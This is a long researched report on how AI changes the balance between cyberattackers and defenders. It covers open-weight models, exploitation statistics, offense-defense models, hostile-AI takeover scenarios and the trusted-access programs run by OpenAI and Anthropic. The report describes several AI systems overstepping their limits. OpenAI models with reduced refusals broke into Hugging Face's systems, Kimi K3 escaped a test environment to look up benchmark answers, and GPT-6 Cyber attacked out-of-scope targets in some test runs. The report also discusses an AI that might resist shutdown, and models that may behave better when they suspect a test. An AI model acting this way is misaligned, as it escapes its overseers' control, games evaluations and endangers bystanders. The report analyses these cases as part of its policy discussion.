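Moonshot then tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It had three attempts to solve each task by making the program run code that the model chose.

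| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but it undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Much of the skill probably came from programming in general. Repairing the Linux kernel requires a lot of the knowledge an attacker needs.

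Limits of this kind are harder to remove than refusals, because abliteration can make a model stop refusing but can't supply knowledge the model never had. An attacker who wants the missing skill has to train the model further on attack material, which takes computing power and expertise. Few attackers would bother here, because the released model still solves four tasks in five. They can also download DeepSeek's model, which solves slightly more, so one developer's restraint does little.

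The removal also affects defenders. Everyone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro gets the same weakened version, including a security team that wants a working exploit to prove that a flaw in its own software is serious. A more thorough removal might protect the public better, but it could make the model worse at ordinary programming.

Moonshot said it aimed only to keep open-weight models from extending what AI can do in cyberattacks, and it says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. That standard loosens whenever somebody releases a stronger closed model, so a future Kimi model could solve every task on the test and still meet it.

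### Attackers who train their own

Training a model from scratch would free an attacker from both the provider's monitoring and the open-weight developer's choices, but hardly any attackers seem to do it. According to Markovic, Google found a group linked to China building its own automated attack framework, but that is software for directing a model, not a model itself.

Money is the most obvious obstacle to attackers training a leading model of their own. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, and training a model that large takes a big cluster of specialized chips. A gang that could afford one would usually do better to adapt an existing model for a fraction of the money. It would also have trouble hiring, since the few people who know how to train a leading model can earn a great deal doing it legally.

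A large training project is also hard to hide, because it needs chips, electricity and staff. Governments watch the chip trade closely. In July 2026, the White House accused Moonshot, a well-known company, of using Nvidia chips that US rules ban it from having. A gang would have to assemble its own cluster without attracting the same attention.

An attacker could save money through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. But the attacker would have to collect those outputs from a hosted model, which again exposes them to monitoring. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable.

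An intelligence agency could overcome most of these obstacles because it has a large budget, secret facilities and legal protection at home. So for now, attackers who train their own leading models are likely to be states.

Even a state attacker would have to make its AI system obey. An attacker wants a model that never refuses but still stays on the assigned target and stops when told to. Leaving out safety training prevents refusals, but it can also make the model harder to keep on target and to stop. OpenAI's models, with their refusals reduced, strayed from their test into Hugging Face's systems. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online.

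An AI agent that disobeys can harm the criminal using it. Suppose a gang stays out of prison by never attacking companies in its own country. If its agent breaks into a local hospital because the hospital holds a useful password, the gang may lose that protection. The gang can reduce the risk by supervising the agent more closely, but this brings some of the delay that slows defenders.

If small groups could train general AI, money and expertise would no longer stop them, and their smaller projects would be easier to hide. The AI might still disobey its operator, but that wouldn't help anyone else. A general AI that escaped from a criminal would still be an attacker, and arresting the criminal wouldn't stop it.

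### What lawful status gives defenders

Defenders own or have permission to use the systems they protect, so they can give an AI model the source code, network plans and complete logs. An intruder has to discover or steal that information. GTG-1002 had Claude spend hours mapping networks, when the owners could have looked up the same information. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces joint work with the NCSC, recommends using AI to strengthen systems, detect and investigate intrusions, and automate the response. All three are easier for someone who controls the machines.

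Defenders can also cooperate openly. On November 13, 2026, the FBI warned American organizations about ARTEX, a free tool made for authorized penetration testing that attackers had been using since at least August against targets including banks, hospitals and government bodies. The warning meant that organizations that had never seen the tool could look for it.

Criminals share tools too, but have less reason to trust one another. The server that held exploit_agent also contained scripts for removing back doors that other attackers had left on victims' machines. Google could study the server because its operator had left it exposed to the internet.

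Shared intelligence can stop an attack before it starts. In May 2026, Google reported finding an exploit that it believed someone had developed with AI. The exploit targeted a zero-day, a flaw that attackers use before a patch exists. The attacker had planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented that.

The risk of detection also limits how fast attackers can move. Google found that current AI attack tools "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traffic and code that defenders can recognize. An attacker who wants to stay hidden for months, as a spy usually does, may have to give up much of the speed that makes AI attractive. Google expects the tools to become stealthier as models improve.

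Police and courts give attackers another reason to be careful. In September 2026, The Record reported a two-year sentence for a ransomware operator who had extorted $1.2 million, and the arrest of a suspected hacker in Latvia. The same month, the US Justice Department took down NightmareStresser, a platform for flooding websites with traffic. Police can rarely reach hackers who work for a foreign government, so the threat of prison restrains gangs much more than it restrains groups such as GTG-1002.

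Lawful status also gets a defender early access to the strongest models. A criminal group couldn't simply have applied to join Project Glasswing and use Mythos.

### Attacks so far

By mid-November 2026, organizations that assign ID numbers to software flaws had recorded more than 100,000 that year, over twice the total for 2025. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) attributes the count to VulnCheck, which says researchers found most of the flaws with the help of AI. The share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%.

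Because the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit held steady, the number of exploited flaws grew as fast as the total. At 1.4%, attackers exploit 700 of 50,000 recorded flaws and 1,400 of 100,000.

Google's count of exploited flaws also rose, from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 in January to August 2026, according to *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026). The table converts these counts to monthly averages.

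| Flaws exploited per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Rated high-risk by Google | 2.3 | 9.4 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |

The monthly average rose by about two thirds overall and roughly quadrupled for high-risk flaws. In August, attackers exploited 22 zero-days. Google published most of these figures on September 30, eight days after Martin wrote in The Record that nobody had observed a rise in attacks to match the record rate of patching. The newer data make that claim less reassuring, but new flaws were appearing much faster than attackers were exploiting them. Monthly disclosures more than doubled between January and August, and Google saw attackers exploit only one in 431 of the year's flaws.

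Much of the growth came from flaws that software makers had already patched. Google suggests that attackers may be using AI to compare old and new versions of a program, which reveals what the patch fixed (Greig, 2026, *Google*). A tool called Exploit_agent does this for popular web applications, then writes an exploit and runs it. Google says this was part of the first AI-driven exploitation it had seen without a person involved.

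Defenders' discoveries can therefore help attackers. In early 2026, an AI research agent found a serious flaw in remote-access software from BeyondTrust. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of disclosure, and five more did so within a week. According to *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026), the security company Rapid7 found an average of three days between the disclosure and exploitation of serious flaws. If an organization takes two weeks to approve a patch, attackers will often have started exploiting the flaw by then.

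It is harder to tell how much of this activity involves AI. Rapid7 found that AI played an operational part in 8% of the threat reports it tracked from July to September. Its head of intelligence, Christiaan Beek, said that AI-driven discovery had exploded but that a matching explosion in exploitation "hasn't materialized." The 8% is probably an underestimate, because a victim's records may show which commands an intruder ran without showing whether a person or a model wrote them.

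Finding a flaw is also only part of an attack, and AI has not made the other parts as easy. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that fake AI-written exploits are now common for well-known flaws, and that many supposed exploits on public code-sharing sites contain no exploit. These fakes waste the time of attackers who download them, but also of defenders who have to check whether the danger is real.

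All of these counts may lag behind events. Victims often discover a break-in months later, and Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that its figures can change as investigators uncover past incidents. Official lists of exploited flaws can also be slow. On November 8, VulnCheck released details of new flaws in OpenEMR, a free medical records system, and put vulnerable copies online as decoys. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers began exploiting five flaws within 24 hours. Over 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight flaws. As of December 4, the US government's list of exploited flaws included none of the eight.

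The share of published flaws that are exploited could also hold steady at 1.4% while risk rises. More organizations can now register flaws, so the published total grows even if software is no worse than before, which pushes the share down. Partly for this reason, Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws, deliberately omits this share.

Counting exploited flaws also misses attacks that don't need a flaw. GTG-1002 used stolen passwords to move through its victims' networks, and intruders can also use them to get in. If a gang used AI to try stolen passwords at ten times as many companies, the number of exploited flaws wouldn't change.

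## Can better-resourced defenders win despite their limits?

Defenders as a group have far more money, computers and skilled people than attackers do. That lead can make up for a limit on what defenders may do if spending more gets them the same protection another way. It can't make up for a law that forbids the only defense that would work, and it may not be enough when thousands of attackers are trying and one success would be catastrophic.

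### The strategy-stealing assumption

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) describes what must be true for people to keep such a lead against a hostile AI. For any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources must have an analogous strategy that gains them similar influence. That influence must be flexible, like money or computing power, so that people can decide later how to use it.

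The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy. Christiano explained to a commenter that the people's AI uses the same planning methods as the hostile one to find the strategy for itself, rather than watching the hostile AI and copying it.

Christiano needed the assumption for an argument by another researcher, Jessica Taylor. Suppose a hostile AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and people with AI that serves them control the other 99%. Those people can be divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the hostile AI. If every group can do as well as the AI, all 100 players end up with equal shares, and people keep 99% of the influence.

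In this scenario, people could accept a lot of restraint without losing much influence. If their limits made them half as effective, and influence were proportional to effective resources, their 99 shares would count as 49.5 against the hostile AI's one, leaving them with 98% of the influence.

That calculation covers only losses from restraint. The assumption fails when an option is forbidden, because the hostile AI then has a strategy that people are not allowed to use. They have to hope that some permitted strategy works just as well.

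### Exceptions that come from restraint

Christiano lists many ways the assumption could fail, and Lukas Finnveden, in a reply under the post, sorts most of them into three groups. One is that some goals are easier to pursue than others. A developer can more easily train an AI system for a goal that is easy to check, such as making money, than for one that is hard to check, such as helping people live well. Institutions have the same problem, and groups coordinate more easily around simple goals. Restraint doesn't cause these problems, which would handicap people even if they accepted no limits.

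Another group of failures arises because the two sides aren't just dividing a fixed prize. A hostile AI could threaten to cause human extinction unless people give in. People could in theory make the same threat, but they would be threatening what they want to protect. This strategy is unethical, though most defenders would have no use for it anyway.

Restraint matters most in the remaining group, where people want things besides influence. They want to stay alive and sane, among many other things, and most don't want to hurt bystanders. A group that gives up influence to spare bystanders gets something it values, but ends up with less influence than an opponent who doesn't care about harming them.

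Wei Dai, another commenter, suggested that a hostile AI might exploit this by choosing a strategy that decent people wouldn't copy, such as one that involves creating huge numbers of suffering digital minds. Christiano replied that it wasn't clear whether this was possible. Criminals already use a simpler version of the tactic when they attack a bank from a clinic's server, since the bank's reluctance to harm the clinic protects them.

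A hostile AI can also take risks that people refuse to take. Christiano didn't think this was a big problem, because it seems much easier to cause extinction on purpose than by accident. Wei Dai answered that some people want to kill everyone, for instance to end suffering, and could build AI systems with that goal. Christiano agreed that anyone who wants a barren universe has an advantage.

The longest dispute under the post is about corrigibility. Wei Dai argues that an AI system that defers to its users also defers to their mistakes, which an opponent can exploit. If the users must understand a strategy before approving it, their AI can't use strategies too complex for them, while the hostile AI can.

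Christiano answers that users can judge a plan without understanding all of it. They could tell the AI to gain resources and keep those resources under the users' control, then have other AI systems help them evaluate its proposals. The AI would pursue what the users would want after careful reflection, including their wish to stay in control.

Wei Dai objected that this could undo the safeguard. If the AI decides that its users would, on reflection, want it to keep running, it may resist when they try to shut it down. Christiano accepted that people might want to always enforce corrigibility for safety, even where they wouldn't prefer it on reflection.

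How much corrigibility disadvantages people in a conflict therefore depends on which form they insist on. Keeping a working stop button is a small disadvantage, but requiring that they understand every plan could make them lose the conflict.

### What a ten-to-one lead buys

A simple formula shows when a large lead can pay for restraint. Suppose that

defender's chance of winning = D / (D + A),

where D and A are the defender's and attacker's effective resources, meaning what each has left after restraint. A defender with ten times the attacker's resources wins 10 contests in 11, or 91%. If restraint wastes half of those resources, the defender still leads five to one and wins 5 contests in 6, or 83%. Doubling the budget would restore the original odds.

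The formula treats every limit as a restraint cost. If the bank can stop a fraud only by logging in to the clinic's server, its effective resources are zero, and multiplying its budget by ten or a hundred doesn't change that. If the bank can also hold suspicious transfers for a day, it has a lawful defense to spend money on, and the formula applies again.

Money may also not make up for a difference in intelligence. In *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, Eli Tyre imagines two AI systems fighting with drones, one with a "smartness" of 100 and the other with 150, and asks how many extra drones the less intelligent system would need. If it needs twice as many, a defender with ten times as many can use a safer but weaker AI and still win. If better tactics beat almost any number of drones, a limit that makes the defender's AI even slightly less capable could cause the defender to lose every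 battle.

Destructive attacks pose a different problem, because the defender gains nothing by copying them. If a hostile AI releases a deadly virus, people with ten times its laboratories would make nobody safer by releasing viruses of their own. They need vaccines, masks and clean air, which may take far more than ten times the attacker's resources. A threat to retaliate might deter an attacker that wants to survive, but not one that wants everyone dead.

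Attackers can also choose the kind of attack against which the defender's lead helps least. Tyre argues that they need only one method that favors offense, provided it is cheap or easy to hide. Expensive weapons are less worrying because governments can restrict them. Only about nine countries have nuclear weapons, partly because making them takes scarce uranium and a complicated development process.

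A reader objected that Russia could choose among many ways to attack Ukraine and still didn't defeat it. Tyre replied that aggressors usually want to conquer their targets rather than annihilate them, and that Russia could have destroyed Ukraine with nuclear weapons. This is a reasonable answer for a hostile AI that wants to get rid of people, but it is less relevant to criminals, who need victims who can still pay.

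History gives some grounds for hope. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues that new technologies have seldom shifted the balance much, citing the lack of a clear long-run trend in conflict deaths. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* replies that these deaths don't measure the balance. If conquest were easy, for example, the victim might surrender at once and few people would die. The record also contains only conflicts that humanity survived, so it is weak evidence about one that could kill everyone.

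### When one success is enough

The ratio formula describes a single contest, but defenders face many. If n attackers each try once, independently, and each has a chance p of succeeding, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a defender has a thousand times each attacker's resources but loses half of its own resources to restraint, each attacker's chance of success rises from roughly 0.1% to 0.2% under the ratio formula.

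| Independent attempts | At least one success, 0.1% each | At least one success, 0.2% each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 2% |
| 100 | 10% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 86% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

With 1,000 attempts, the limit raises the chance of at least one successful attack from 63% to 86%, although the defender still wins 99.8% of the individual contests. The limit matters much less when there are very few or very many attempts. With ten, it adds about one percentage point, and with 5,000, at least one attack will almost certainly succeed either way.

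The harm a successful attack does matters as much as its likelihood. A bank that faces 1,000 attempted frauds would expect one loss without the limit and two with it, and it can budget for either. If a single success meant a deadly pandemic, almost no limit would justify raising the chance of at least one success by 23 percentage points.

But dropping the limit could be just as dangerous. Suppose 1,000 defenders drop it and each attacker's chance falls back to 0.1%, but each defender's unrestrained AI also has a 0.1% chance of causing the same catastrophe. With 2,000 chances of 0.1% each, the total risk is 86% again. OpenAI's models caused this kind of accident, on a much smaller scale, when they broke into Hugging Face.

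The assumption of independence probably makes these figures too high. Attackers who use the same open-weight model may try similar methods, so a defense that stops one may stop most of the others. Defenders can also learn from early failures. In the extreme case where all 1,000 attempts succeed or fail together, the limit raises the chance of catastrophe only from 0.1% to 0.2%.

Reducing the number of attackers can also make up for a limit on defenders. With 500 independent attempts, each with a 0.2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds falls back to 63%. In this example, keeping a dangerous tool from half the people who would misuse it lowers the risk as much as removing the limit would.

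### When both sides invest more

A change in total investment can help one side even if the ratio between the two sides' investments stays the same. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modeled ground invasions and the search for unknown software flaws. In both models, the attacker benefits at first when both sides invest more, and the defender benefits later.

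Building a border wall is similar. A country that can only afford to wall off half its border gains little, because an invader can go through the gap. If it doubles its spending and closes the gap, the whole wall becomes useful.

For software, Garfinkel and Dafoe count the zero-days an attacker can expect to hold, meaning the flaws that the attacker has found and the defender has missed:

zero-days = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

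N is the total number of flaws, and A and D are the attacker's and defender's efforts, with one unit of effort finding one flaw on average. The first part of the formula is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which can't exceed N, and the rest is the share the defender misses. The table applies the formula to a program with 100 flaws, first with equal effort on both sides and then with a limit that wastes a fifth of the defender's effort.

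| Effort by each side | Zero-days without the limit | Zero-days with the limit | Added by the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.2 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 25 | 30 | 5 |
| 90 | 9 | 25.2 | 16.2 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 125 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The limit does more harm as both sides invest more, until each invests 100, which is just enough for an unrestrained defender to find every flaw. Beyond that point the harm shrinks, and at 125 it disappears because the defender finds every flaw despite the limit. For a defender who can't invest that much, restraint may do more harm as both sides improve.

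The formula also shows why a favorable ratio isn't always enough. A defender who invests 100 against an attacker's 10 finds every flaw and leaves the attacker with no zero-days. If restraint halves the defender's effort, the lead is still five to one, but the defender now misses half the flaws and the attacker can expect to hold five.

Real software is harder to defend than the model suggests, because programmers keep adding flaws and defenders have to fix the ones they find. Project Glasswing's backlog shows how far repair can lag behind discovery. But Garfinkel and Dafoe show that defenders benefit if the two sides tend to find the same flaws, which may happen more often when both use similar AI tools.

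Some conflicts may never reach the point where investment favors defense. Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defense is one of them. Suppose each interceptor has an 80% chance of destroying its target, and a ship fires two at every incoming missile. On average, 4 missiles get through in an attack of 100, and 40 in an attack of 1,000. If restraint leaves the ship with one interceptor per missile, those numbers rise to 20 and 200. The ship can't solve this by firing ever more interceptors, because they would get in one another's way.

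In the software model, defense wins because the defender can eventually cover every route of attack, which Garfinkel and Dafoe call defensive saturation. If the law keeps defenders from covering one route, they can't reach saturation, and attackers can use that route however much is spent on the others. Extra investment is therefore most likely to reduce the effect of restraint where defenders control everything they need to protect, as a company does when it repairs its own software.

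### General AI in many hands

If small groups could train general AI, defenders would face many potential attackers, any of whom might invent new routes of attack. Seth Herd is pessimistic about whether defenders could keep up in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, while Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is more hopeful.

Herd imagines a growing number of groups with general AI that obeys them and can improve itself. He compares their situation to a prisoner's dilemma played only once. All would be better off if nobody attacked, but each has a reason to strike before somebody else does. An AI that hides and builds strength can choose when to attack, and Herd thinks the first group to abandon all restraint will probably win.

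One reader saw a contradiction between this and Herd's claim that the first group with general AI would find it hard to stop everyone else from building it. If whoever attacks first wins, a responsible group could stop the others by attacking first. The reply in the discussion was that such an attack might work but still be bloody and dangerous. Responsible people might keep putting it off until the worst group acted instead, and their restraint would then have decided the outcome.

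After the discussion, Herd concluded that humanity could survive for a while if a handful of governments controlled all such AI. He didn't expect this to last unless the AI systems devised better ways to cooperate than people have.

Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) answers a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In the scenario's pessimistic ending, a hostile AI called Consensus-1 secretly spreads a dozen biological weapons in major cities in 2030 and kills almost everyone. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defenses barely improve.

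He estimates that better air filtering and ventilation could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of four. Immediately telling people that they are infected could cut it by another factor of three, and strengthening people's immune systems could cut it by a further factor of 1.5. Together, these measures would cut it by a factor of 18. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune, so with these measures each case would lead to about one more at most. This assumes that nearly everyone adopts the measures and that each works equally well alongside the others. A designed weapon could also spread by routes other than air.

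Buterin also expects software security to favor defenders eventually, because developers will use AI to find the flaws in critical code before they release it. He wants people to have AI on their own devices that is loyal to them and helps them resist manipulation. Even if this AI were somewhat weaker than the manipulator's, they wouldn't have to face the manipulator alone.

Most of this suits defenders who obey the law. Buterin prefers defenses that "armor the sheep" to ones that "hunt down all the wolves," and a city can clean the air in its schools without searching anybody's property. But some of his ideas would run into limits, such as an automatic system that detects a new pathogen and produces instructions for adjusting people's immune systems, which they could apply immediately. That would leave no time for human trials like those for Moderna's vaccine.

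Buterin's hopes depend on three conditions. Local authorities that the hostile AI doesn't control must run physical security, the AI must be unable to hack everyone's defenses at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody tries to resist. He argues that defenders wouldn't have to win outright, because a good chance of even partial failure would discourage an AI that already had a powerful position to lose.

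In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agrees that armor is better where it works. But he points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because protecting everyone with body armor isn't feasible. He also fears that a hostile AI with a six-month lead would win, and expects making AI safe to set a company back by more than three months. If he is right, restraint could use up much of the delay that defenders can survive. Tom Davidson replied that building infrastructure and taking over the world would each take years, so a six-month delay seemed tolerable.

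Other critics doubt that the defenses would be ready in time or work as promised. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who hadn't yet read Buterin's essay, asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis. Abram Demski noted that in the AI 2027 scenario, the most capable AI systems are all allied, and people would depend on them to design the defenses. Those systems could simply fail to produce the defense that mattered.

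Defenders might also be reluctant to use a capable AI system even if it was on their side. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, lists people's lack of trust in good AI among the reasons it could fail to stop hostile AI. In an earlier essay that Max Ra quotes, Byrnes writes that out-of-control AI could steal, lie and start wars, and wouldn't have to coordinate people with different aims. One remedy he considers is to defend the world with good AI that isn't corrigible, but this would remove the safeguard against developers' mistakes.

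Herd and Buterin disagree about whether defenders can close off routes of attack faster than AI opens new ones. Buterin assumes they can, at least for the systems that keep people alive, while Herd assumes a hidden AI can keep looking until it finds a route they have missed. If Buterin is right, defenders can win mostly by lawful means, and restraint makes their work slower and more expensive. If Herd is right, somebody has to find the hidden AI before it is ready, and the law leaves that search to governments.

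They also disagree about how many groups should have advanced AI. Buterin thinks defense becomes unrealistic when one group gets far ahead, so he wants the technology to spread. Herd thinks the best hope is to keep the number small. If each group has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, going from 100 groups to 1,000 raises the total risk from about 10% to 63%. Spreading the technology would have to make each group's chance ten times smaller to keep the total risk the same.

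## Can safeguards be relaxed for defenders alone?

Companies can relax safeguards for defenders alone if they host the model themselves and check who is using it. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2026, and OpenAI's tests suggest that a model can refuse much less security work and still attack only the machines it has permission to attack. But approval takes time, some legitimate defenders don't qualify, and anyone who steals an approved account gets the same help as its owner. Defenders who don't want to depend on a provider can run an open-weight model instead, though attackers can download the same one.

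### How trusted access works

A request for a working exploit often contains nothing to show whether a bank's tester or a criminal sent it. Trusted access supplies the missing information by checking people before they ask. The schemes differ in detail, but they work roughly like this:

1. The applicant proves who they are and explains what work they do.
2. The provider assigns the applicant to a tier, which sets the work they may use the model for.
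3. The approved account gets weaker filters, a model with different training, or both.
4. The provider logs and monitors what the account does.
5. If the provider finds misuse, it can withdraw the access.

Suppose 4,000 requests for exploits come from defenders and 100 from criminals, and the two groups' requests can't be told apart by their wording. Suppose also that an identity check approves the senders of 90% of the defenders' requests and 2% of the criminals'.

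| Policy | Defenders' requests answered | Criminals' requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | 4,000 | 100 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 |
| Answer approved users | 3,600 | 2 |

The check turns away 400 legitimate requests, and two criminal ones get through.

### OpenAI's program

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that the company's models improved from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November on capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice exercises in breaking into systems. OpenAI set up Trusted Access for Cyber, and in April 2026 it released GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted professionals. In May it introduced Daybreak, a wider program for defenders.

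Approval didn't end refusals. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) describes a June update that made the next model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive, but security researchers told OpenAI that it still persistently refused their requests.

In August, OpenAI split Daybreak into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives defenders the company's general models without the separate cyber filters, for work such as malware analysis, incident response and code review. Daybreak Red offers models trained specially to find flaws, prove that an exploit works and test a system's security. The newest at the time was GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI had trained to refuse less.

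OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how often each version completed advanced requests, such as getting around a login or chaining several exploits.

| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference on this test, because the model itself refused the requests. OpenAI had to train another model to help a tester with them. The test provides little evidence of how useful Blue is for ordinary defense, since OpenAI filled it with the kind of request Blue isn't meant to handle.

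In one of OpenAI's sample prompts, the user asks for a Mac tool that bypasses the system's password prompts and decrypts the cookies saved by the Chrome browser. A tester might need such a tool, as might a thief trying to get into someone's accounts. GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to help, while the other three versions refused. The user doesn't mention having permission, so the only protection against the thief is OpenAI's control over who can use the model.

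The special training increased the model's willingness to help more than its skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol at ExploitGym, which tests turning known flaws into working attacks, but Sol did better on a harder exploit test with the standard step limit. Sol also did better at finding flaws and writing them up, which OpenAI attributes to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter reports. Jared Atkinson, of the security company SpecterOps, said that in under a day GPT-5.6-Cyber had finished work that earlier models had failed to complete over weeks of occasional attempts. OpenAI chose this testimonial, which doesn't show how much of the improvement came from fewer refusals and how much from a newer model.

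OpenAI promised defenders $1 billion in credits in September and released a policy blueprint in October. The credits make its models cheaper to use, but defenders still need approval to get a model that refuses fewer requests.

### More willing, but within bounds

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, based on GPT-6 Astra, on November 5 and rates it Critical for cybersecurity, the top level in its framework for dangerous capabilities. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that researchers used the model to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. That was more than five times as many as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol. The model also found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser.

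It is unclear whether the model is more skilled than Astra. OpenAI reports that the model does better on most cyber tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse. But Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that the security lab Irregular found the two broadly comparable, except on long tasks with many steps. Neither could break into the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's tests.

The larger change is in how well the model keeps to its assigned targets. CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI's training included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident. For the release, OpenAI built a related test called ExploitGym Honeypot. The model gets a difficult assignment with easily hacked services nearby, and any attack on those services counts as a violation.

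GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI saw no violations when it added safety instructions.

A model can agree to a kind of work and still be limited in which machines it does that work on. An agent can be willing to write an exploit for the bank's own server and still leave the clinic's server alone. The law treats human testers similarly, allowing them to use a burglar's methods on a client's system but not on a neighbor's. GPT-6 Cyber therefore removes a disadvantage of restraint for defenders who already have permission, while keeping the limit that protects bystanders.

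A 0.07% violation rate still matters for agents that work around the clock, because it gives about a 50% chance of at least one violation in 1,000 runs. The risk would be smaller if real assignments offer fewer temptations than a test full of easy targets, but it might be larger if models behave better when they suspect a test. The result with safety instructions is also hard to interpret, because even zero violations in 1,300 runs would be compatible with a true rate of about 0.2%.

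Training a model to stay in scope also doesn't prevent a user from lying about the scope. If a criminal with a stolen account writes that a hospital's network is an authorized target, GPT-6 Cyber may attack the hospital while staying within the stated scope. A provider could reduce this risk by asking for proof that the user controls the target. Companies that issue security certificates for websites already do something similar by asking applicants to place a code on the site.

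### Anthropic's program

Anthropic first restricted access to a whole family of models rather than training a special version. In April 2026 it gave about 50 organizations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that Anthropic then added about 150 more, all of which had to meet security criteria. Anthropic said that a general release would need safeguards strong and precise enough to prevent misuse, and that it knew of no developer that had built them.

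A separate Cyber Verification Program let vetted professionals use Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models with weaker filters. The program was free, but members had to let Anthropic retain their data.

Anthropic also tried restricting the task instead of the user. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that business customers could run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests patches. This gives a company much of the defensive benefit without an open-ended conversation in which somebody could ask for an attack. But the product doesn't help an analyst who needs to interpret a log full of malicious commands.

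On October 6, Anthropic merged Glasswing and the verification program into one three-tier scheme, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026).

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can join |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis and similar work | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, and researchers with a record of reporting flaws |
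| Red Team | The same, plus authorized penetration testing and simulated attacks | Organizations only |
| Specialized | Tests of safety-critical systems such as power grids and flight systems, with the fewest restrictions | A small group that Anthropic vets with the US government |

All three tiers include Mythos models, but some blocks remain even for approved users. The Red Team tier still stops requests to deploy ransomware or cause physical harm (Blanco, 2026, *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso*).

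The Red Team tier lets Anthropic tell some penetration testers from criminals, which a better filter could not do. The Defense tier is harder to justify, because Anthropic's own rules class incident response and malware analysis as benign, so a perfect filter would let anyone do them. But Anthropic says in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that its public models "block most cyber work" while it tries to reduce false alarms. Defenders therefore have to do the paperwork for verification partly to get around the filter's mistakes.

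Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to Anthropic's count, which is based on 33 partners' reports. Anthropic thinks the real number is at least five times higher. Far more flaws have been found than fixed. The count is good evidence that restricted access can be useful to those who have it, but it can't show how many of the flaws attackers would have found.

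Google has taken a similar route. Its Fairwind program gives vetted defenders the Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails.

### Who gets left out

Anthropic lets individuals and customers on its smaller business plans apply only for the Defense tier, so a freelance penetration tester can't join the Red Team tier, however good their record. This limit makes sense if a company is easier to check and hold responsible than an individual, but small organizations are the least able to hire someone else when the model refuses.

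Defenders that would never apply for access may still get help indirectly. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI lets companies including CrowdStrike, IBM and Cisco build Daybreak's models into their security products. A school, for example, could benefit through software it buys, but it would have no say over what that software is allowed to do and would depend on two companies instead of one.

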